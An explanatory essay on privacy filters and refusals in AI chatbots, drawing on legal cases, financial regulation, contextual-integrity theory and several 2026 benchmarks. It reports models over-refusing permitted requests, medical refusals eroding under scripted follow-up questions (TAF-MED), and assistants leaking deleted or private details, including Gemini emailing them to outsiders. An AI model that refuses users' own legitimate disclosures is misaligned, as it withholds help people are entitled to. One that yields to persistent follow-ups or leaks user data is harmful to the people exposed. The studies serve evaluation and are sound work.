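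A personal-data filter would have done little for Heppner. Prosecutors knew whose documents they had, and the damaging part was the reasoning about his defence, which contains no pattern for a detector to find. They also got the documents from his home, so the provider couldn't have kept them secret even by deleting every conversation immediately. Deletion protects people better when an opponent demands the records from the provider. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of AI developers' privacy policies, warns of the risks when companies keep data indefinitely and also covers their use of sensitive information in training.

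The ruling therefore supports a warning more than a block. The tenant in Leeds risks little, since the landlord already knows the rent, the arrears and the date of the notice. But if the tenant added that they had secretly sublet the flat last year, and the landlord obtained the conversation, the landlord could have another reason to seek an eviction. A short warning before the first question could tell people that a court might order what they write to be disclosed, and advise them to speak to a lawyer before describing anything they might have done wrong.

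Lawyers have their own duty to protect clients' secrets. Confidentiality was the main concern for everyone Cheong and colleagues interviewed, and participants said they would never enter information that identified a client unless their office had approved the tool. One wanted a "closed universe" that could take as much information as possible, so that it would give better answers. Some had signed agreements with prosecutors not to put sensitive evidence into AI systems, even for transcription.

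Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) advises businesses to set up legal chatbots as agents of their lawyers and have lawyers oversee their use. Legal-aid groups may be able to offer the public similar chatbots, which would have a stronger claim to privilege than ordinary public ones, though Rakoff's remark about lawyers directing the work was only a suggestion.

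### Masking the card number and keeping the illness

The rules for payment cards favour masking. The card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires businesses that store, process or transmit card numbers to make stored numbers unreadable. They can normally show staff only the first few digits and the last four, and they can't keep the security code after the payment goes through. If customers type full card numbers into a chatbot that saves its conversations, the standard also covers those records and usually the systems connected to them.

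A bank can avoid most of this by masking all but the last four digits of a card number before it saves anything. It can still help a customer who writes that a shop charged them twice, because "the card ending 4417" is enough to tell their debit card from their credit card. Rejecting messages that contain card numbers would delay customers, perhaps while they were trying to freeze a stolen card.

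Protocol Wealth, an American investment adviser, masks personal details in a similar way. In an example from its *We Open Sourced Our AI Privacy Layer*, the software hides the name and address of "John Smith at 42 Oak Lane" but passes his income of $425,000 and 32% tax bracket to the model. Like Salesforce's software, it restores the hidden details afterwards. The example also shows why family status matters, since a single person with that income would be in the 35% bracket. The account is promotional and its excerpted example doesn't test the software's accuracy, but anyone can inspect the published code.

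British financial regulation encourages people to disclose facts about their lives. In 2021, the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how financial firms treat customers, published guidance on vulnerable customers. These are people at greater risk of harm because of poor health, a life event such as bereavement, little ability to absorb a financial shock, or limited skills or confidence with money. Under the guidance, firms should make it easy for these customers to say what they need, and should record it so that they don't have to keep repeating it.

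Suppose a borrower tells a lender's chatbot, "I had a stroke in August and can't keep up with my loan." The lender could pause the payments or pass the borrower to a specialist team. A filter that rejected health information would block the disclosure that the FCA wants firms to encourage. The FCA's guidance doesn't override data protection law, so the lender still needs a lawful basis for recording the stroke and should explain how it will use the information. Even without a filter, some borrowers won't mention an illness because they fear the lender will hold it against them.

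The two sets of rules are compatible, even within one message. If the borrower had included a card number, the lender could mask the number and keep the mention of the stroke.

It also matters who runs the chatbot. The person with the old credit card can safely tell a debt charity that they owe the money, because only an admission to the lender or its agent can restart the six-year period. If that period were still running, a signed message to the lender's chatbot might count as an admission.

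### Bank chatbots since 2023

In June 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that the ten largest American banks all used chatbots and that about 37% of the population had dealt with one in the previous year. It warned that chatbots could fail to recognise that a customer was disputing a charge, and could keep customers going in loops without letting them reach a human. A customer whose message a privacy filter keeps rejecting is stuck in the same way, though the report predates most banks' use of large language models and didn't measure how often filters blocked anyone.

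The bureau said in August 2024 that it planned to act against unhelpful bank chatbots, but it had issued no rule on them when the administration changed in January 2025. That May, it withdrew dozens of older guidance documents on other subjects.

In Britain the question has come up again in the Mills Review, the FCA's study of how AI will affect personal finance. In its response, *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, the charity Citizens Advice reports that some clients have acted on bad advice from chatbots and that others refuse to believe an adviser who contradicts one. It also criticises the advice for lacking nuance and sometimes citing invented cases. Citizens Advice doesn't say whether those clients had left out important facts or the chatbots had got the law wrong. Letting people share more would help only where they had left out facts.

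Citizens Advice also expects chatbots to make customer service worse and asks the FCA to explain what its existing consumer-protection rules require when firms use AI. The FCA's answer could settle whether a lender meets those rules if its chatbot turns away a borrower for mentioning a stroke.

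## How to tell self-disclosure from misuse

A lender's chatbot that turns away a borrower for mentioning a stroke reacts only to the type of information in the message. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Helen Nissenbaum (2019), an information scientist at Cornell Tech, argues that this type alone doesn't determine whether sharing information violates anyone's privacy. Her theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its social setting, such as medicine, banking or friendship. The theory has no presumption against sharing. A patient who describes symptoms to a doctor gives up no privacy, because doing so follows medical norms.

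A description of an information flow needs five parameters: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms of transfer, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. Consent is the most familiar term of transfer, but information can also be shared in confidence, for money, or because a law requires it. If a description leaves out any of the five parameters, people may interpret it differently.

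Suppose three people write to a chatbot. A patient with multiple sclerosis wants to appeal an insurer's refusal. A woman asks whether her mother, Margaret, is taking the right dose of apixaban. A man types his former partner's new address and asks how to find out when she is home alone.

| | Patient | Daughter | Stalker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | Her mother | His former partner |
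| Sender | The patient | The daughter | The stalker |
| Recipient | The chatbot's provider | The chatbot's provider | The chatbot's provider |
| Type of information | Diagnosis, member number | Age, kidney disease, medicine | Home address |
| Terms of transfer | Given freely to get help | Told in confidence to arrange care | Passed on against her wishes |

A filter that searches for identifiers or diagnoses checks only the type of information. A filter that bans third-party data also checks whether the information is about the sender, but it would block a daughter writing about her parent as well as a stalker writing about his target. The difference between those two cases is the terms on which the information was shared, which users rarely state in a message.

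Even the terms on which someone received information may not separate self-disclosure from misuse. The man could have received the address properly, perhaps because the couple share a child. The danger is in what he wants to do with it, which the five parameters of Nissenbaum's theory don't cover. Her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged adding a sixth parameter for use, and Nissenbaum writes that she is "increasingly persuaded" that the theory may require one. For a chatbot, the intended use is often the easiest thing to observe, because the user has to ask for something.

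The theory is harder to apply where norms haven't settled. Privacy in Context's *Interactive Glossary*, a guide to the theory, starts by identifying the social setting, but people can use the same chat window for medical advice, banking and keeping a diary. For new practices like this, Nissenbaum weighs the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purpose of the setting. In medicine, that purpose explains much of the duty of confidentiality. Patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors, switch doctors or avoid care, which endangers their own health and sometimes other people's. A filter meant to protect privacy can also drive people away from help if it rejects their symptoms.

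### Five questions and five actions

A service can apply the theory by asking questions about each message. Whose data is it? What does the user want done? Does the service need this particular item to respond? Where will the message be stored, and for how long? What happens, and to whom, if the service judges wrongly? These invented messages show how the answers point to different actions.

| Message | What decides it | Action |
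|---|---|---|
| I had a stroke in August and can't keep up with my loan. What can I do? | The illness is the sender's own, and the answer depends on it | Answer |
| I have multiple sclerosis and my member number is 7302 1185 4096 2213. How do I appeal? | General advice doesn't require the number | Mask the number and answer |
| My landlord wants me out over arrears. Does it matter that I secretly sublet the flat? | A court might order disclosure of the stored message | Warn the user and ask whether to continue |
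| What has happened to my claim? My member number is 7302 1185 4096 2213. | The lookup requires the number, and the reply would reveal a private file | Move to a secure channel |
| This is my ex's new address. How do I find out when she's home alone? | The answer could put someone else in danger | Refuse |

The same member number appears twice in the table with different actions, so the service can't choose an action from the data type alone. It also has to consider the request.

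Judging whether an item is necessary is the least reliable step. Even GPT-4o scored only 0.72 for relevance on single-person prompts in PII-Bench. A cautious default is to mask identifiers that the service can't use and leave ages, dates, amounts and illnesses visible. This default gets some cases wrong, but it would not mask Margaret's age.

A secure channel here is one where the service has checked who the user is, for example through a sign-in or a one-time code. It suits requests that a stranger and the rightful owner would word the same way. It is also a legitimate place to send the number, since the insurer's claims system already holds it.

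Once the tenant mentions the sublet, the service already has that information, so a warning then should include an offer to delete the message.

The question in "warn and ask" should be about what the user wants. Requiring users to answer "Is this your own data?" before helping them would achieve little, because a dishonest user can say yes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behavior, bars models from asking users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Models should still ask questions that improve the answer. For example, if a message doesn't make clear whether the 82-year-old it mentions is the patient, the model should ask, because the dose depends on it.

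### When a block does more good than harm

The last of the five questions, about the results of an error, has a simple mathematical form. Let p be the probability that answering would harm someone, H the size of that harm, and C the cost to a legitimate user of losing the help. Answering has an expected cost of p × H. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because only legitimate users lose anything that should count. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

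p × H > (1 − p) × C,

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H).

If the harm is 20 times as bad as the lost help, so C is 1 and H is 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The service should answer if the probability of harm is below this threshold and block if it is above.

| Harm compared with the lost help | Block when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 20 times as bad | 4.8% |
| 200 times as bad | 0.5% |
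| A million times as bad | about one in a million |

In the invented example of a million messages, 5% of the identifiers belonged to someone other than the user. If all of those messages led to harm, p would be 5%, and blocking every message with an identifier would barely be justified at the 20-to-1 ratio. But most people who mention someone else are more like the daughter than the stalker. If one in ten of the third-party messages led to harm, p would be 0.5%, and the harm would have to be about 200 times as bad as the lost help to justify the block.

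The last row of the table fits the dangers that Anthropic's biology classifier is meant to prevent. If a wrong answer could contribute to an epidemic, even a tiny probability of misuse is enough to justify a block, but the probability that a list of a child's symptoms is misuse might be below one in a million.

C also varies. If blocked, someone asking about a parking fine may only be delayed an hour, while Margaret might keep taking twice the recommended dose. If her loss is 10 and the harm is still 20, the threshold rises to 33%. A service that uses one threshold for every subject will block too many people who have serious problems.

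The formula holds only if a block prevents all the harm, and often it doesn't. If the user could find the same information with a search engine three times out of four, the block prevents only a quarter of the harm. H then falls from 20 to 5, and the threshold rises from 4.8% to 17%.

It also compares only answering and blocking, when masking the sensitive details may be better than either. Suppose p is 10%, and masking would remove 90% of the harm while losing 2% of the help. With the original values, the expected loss is 2.0 for answering, 0.9 for blocking and about 0.22 for masking. Masking works when the danger comes from exposing an identifier, as when someone pastes a sister's medical letter into a chatbot, but not for the stalker, whose request would be just as dangerous with the address masked.

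Nobody has measured H or C for any of the filters described so far, so a service can't use the formula to calculate its settings. The formula is still useful because it requires whoever chooses the settings to put a number on the lost help.

### Risk to the user's own privacy

H should cover harm from the answer, mainly to other people. It should not include the risk that the user's own message will leak, because that would lower the threshold and make the service refuse to answer users for their own protection.

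The risk of a leak comes from storage, and a service can reduce it without refusing to answer. Suppose a diagnosis has a 1% chance of leaking during a year in storage, a leak would do 20 units of harm, and the person loses 1 unit if the service refuses. The expected harm from a leak is 0.2 units, well below the loss from a refusal. Deleting the message after a month would reduce the expected harm to about 0.02 units, if the risk is spread evenly over the year, and masking the name would reduce it further. These figures are invented, but a refusal would have to prevent a much larger harm to be better than a shorter storage period.

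A refusal may not even prevent the leak if, as with Amazon's invocation logs, the service keeps the text of blocked messages.

Treating the two risks separately also lets the person who bears the risk decide whether to take it. Someone may reasonably accept a small chance of exposure to find out whether they can keep their home. But they can only decide if they know how long the service keeps their words and who can read them, and a child may not be able to decide at all. An organisation with no lawful ground for holding health data can't rely on the user's willingness to share it. It should tell people before they type that it can't hold this data, and refer them to a service that can help.

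### Anyone can claim that the data is theirs

All of this seems to depend on taking users at their word. A stalker can claim that his target's address is his own, and an abusive husband can describe his wife's symptoms as his own. OpenAI recognises this problem in its rule on political persuasion. Its models shouldn't write a message tailored to change one person's political views, even if the user asks for help changing their own views, because someone else could pose as that person to get around the rule.

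A user's claim that information is their own is weak evidence because it is easy to make falsely. If honest and dishonest users are equally likely to write "this is mine", those words don't change the probability that the user is honest. The requested action is better evidence because a dishonest user can't change it without giving up what they came for. For example, a stalker who pretends that an address is his own and asks how to contest a parking fine will only get advice about parking fines, which doesn't help him stalk anyone.

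The effect on p can be large. Suppose 0.5% of users who mention an address mean harm, and that they are 50 times as likely as other users to ask at what times the occupant is alone. The probability of harm for that question is then about 20%, well above the 4.8% threshold, whoever the user claims to be. For a question about council tax at the same address, the probability would stay at 0.5% or fall.

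A request doesn't distinguish self-disclosure from misuse when honest and dishonest users want the same thing. A patient might upload a medical record and ask for a plain summary, and so might a husband who has taken the record from his wife's desk. Refusing to summarize an uploaded record would do little good, since the husband can already read it. If only the service holds the file, the answer would give him new information, so the service should check who he is before opening it.

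Requests can also change over a conversation. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) tested how well medical refusals last by running eight models through the same 500 scripted conversations. In each, an invented user described a serious illness, announced a plan to treat it without a doctor and asked for guidance on medication, then asked two follow-up questions worded in advance. In 26% of the conversations, the first answer gave guidance that made the plan easier to carry out. Among those that began with a safe answer, 61% included unsafe guidance later, ranging from 24% for the most consistent model to 96% for the least. An automated judge assigned the labels and agreed with two physicians on 94% of the responses they checked.

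These results, published in August 2026, show that refusals often ended when users asked further questions, even though those users still planned to self-treat. The results cannot show whether announcing such a plan weakens a model's refusals, because every user in the test announced one. A service that judges each request separately would be easy to get past in the same way. It has to judge the latest request in light of the earlier ones, which an input filter that reads one message at a time cannot do.

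The test also involves a user whose claim is true. The person asking is the one at risk, so confirming that the illness is theirs doesn't make the answer safe. Jamil and Schmitt counted explanations of the risk and referrals to professional care as safe answers. For someone with a dental abscess and a swollen face, that kind of answer is far more useful than a bare refusal.

Jamil and Schmitt labelled an answer unsafe if it helped with the declared plan, and did not treat medical information as unsafe in itself. A user who kept quiet about the plan might get much of the same information by asking how doctors treat an infection. OpenAI accepts a similar result when users reveal an illicit purpose. Its models should refuse them, even if they would have given someone else the same information, because helping would amount to endorsing the purpose. That is sensible when someone says they are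 building a bomb, but it could teach patients to leave out the fact that most affects their safety, much as A.D. in the 2024 interviews learned to avoid subjects that triggered a flag.

### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules cover

Under OpenAI's privacy rule, its models must not answer requests for people's private or sensitive information, even if it is available online. For example, they can give a user the phone number of the mayor's office, but not the mayor's personal mobile number. OpenAI's *Consumer privacy* page likewise describes training models to decline requests for a real person's address or contact details. The privacy rule doesn't mention users who ask about themselves.

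A separate OpenAI rule fills much of the gap. Models should translate, summarise, classify or reformat text that the user supplies, even if it contains sensitive personal data. In one example, a user uploads a directory of former students and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation. The model should also assume that the user has the right to share the material. The reason for the rule holds even if that assumption is false, because someone who already has the text gains little from seeing it rearranged, and ordinary software could do the same job.

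Under this rule, a model should extract the social security number from a tax form that the user uploads, the kind of request that Google's fixed filter blocked. The rule covers content that the user includes directly, so it is less clear whether it applies to information the user supplied long ago, such as a blood type that ChatGPT saved six months earlier.

OpenAI's rules also govern only the model. The company reserves the right to block requests at other points in its system. A business that builds on an OpenAI model can also add a filter that rejects a message before the model receives it, in which case the rules don't help the person who sent it.

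OpenAI revised the rules after that version, in December 2025 and August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the privacy rule, though both updates included small edits that the notes don't itemise. The rule has "root" authority, the highest level, so neither users nor developers can override it.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets the general aim of being very helpful while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. Answering someone who describes their own illness fits that aim without a special rule. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports an example in which Claude's response depends on what the user requests rather than who they claim to be. If a user asks which household chemicals could combine to make a dangerous gas, Claude should assume good intent and answer in the interest of safety. If the user asks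 for instructions on making the gas at home, it should hesitate more.

Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* governs what the company does with health data that users provide themselves, but not when Claude should answer.

### Measuring refusals and leaks together

Tests that count only one kind of error can make a bad system look good. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score in *TAF-MED*, and one that answered everything would do equally well on a count of medical refusals. Kim, Yang and Jung (2026), in *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention*, measured both errors. They gave a language model an invented user's profile and asked it for one item at a time, such as an allergy or a phone number, during a task. The model should answer only if the task requires the item and the user's privacy settings allow it. Over-refusal is the share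 of permitted items the model withholds, and over-sharing is the share of forbidden items it reveals.

The team tested three small open models with four privacy settings. This table shows the results for the setting that permits health details. Each cell lists over-refusal first and over-sharing second.

| Model | Settings in the prompt | Model reasons before answering | Internal adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
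| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 58% / 11% | 31% / 27% | 31% / 10% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 42% / 7% | 15% / 27% | 27% / 8% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 16% / 37% | 66% / 10% | 14% / 14% |

Having the model reason first mostly replaced one error with the other. The larger Qwen model's refusals fell from 42% to 15%, but it revealed four times as many forbidden items, which a test that counted only refusals would not have shown. The last column shows the team's own method, which changes the model's internal activity as it writes. It reduced over-refusal in all three models with little increase in over-sharing.

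Kim and colleagues also combine the two rates, weighted equally, into a single error score. With settings in the prompt, the larger Qwen model and Gemma are nearly tied, at 42.1 and 40.6, but they would have very different effects in use, and which is better depends on who uses the service and what they ask for. If revealing a forbidden item is 20 times as bad as withholding a permitted one, Qwen does less damage when more than about 4% of requests ask for forbidden items, and Gemma does less when fewer do.

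These models are far weaker than current commercial ones, and the test concerns items in a stored profile, not messages that a filter blocks. But the same two measures would work for an input filter. A service could report the share of legitimate questions it blocks and the share of harmful ones it lets through.

Any such count also depends on who is asking. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested what five commercial assistants remember about their users. In June and July 2026, the researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika the details of two invented people, spread over ordinary conversations, and later tried to get those details back from the same accounts. They labelled a reply a "safe response" when the assistant withheld a detail but offered some guidance. ChatGPT had the highest rate of safe responses, at 47%, and Claude's was 44%. The researchers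 rated Replika much worse, at 17%.

In all of these tests, though, the request came from the account that had supplied the information. For a real user in that position, the subject and the recipient are the same person, so withholding the answer could just as well count as over-refusal. For example, the "safe" response would poorly serve someone who asks an assistant for the medicines they listed last month.

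Jarin and colleagues have a reason for their label, since the rates come from prompts imitating an attacker who claims urgency or claims to be the owner or an authorised recipient. Several people may share an account, and a thief with an unlocked phone could type the same words as its owner. In that case, the requested action can't distinguish them. The researchers suggest asking for a password or PIN before revealing the most sensitive memories, which would keep the information from a thief but not from the owner.

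The rates also don't separate discretion from gaps in memory. When the conversations were ordinary and the chat history was deleted, the researchers found that Claude had stored 31% of the details. It withheld or failed to provide an answer 87% of the time, probably in large part because it had nothing to reveal.

Disclosure was much more clearly a failure in two other parts of the study. In one, the researchers used the assistants' controls to delete everything, waited 48 hours and asked again. All five assistants still revealed some details. The same person was asking as before, but that user had since told the service to forget the information.

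In the other, Gemini could send emails on the user's behalf. It revealed 59 of the 83 details to an outside recipient at least once, including a home address, an immigration status and treatment after a miscarriage. This was a demonstration with invented data, so it gives little indication of how often such leaks happen to real users. Names, phone numbers and other identifiers had a leak rate of only about 10%, so a filter that searched only for identifiers would have missed most of the leaked details.
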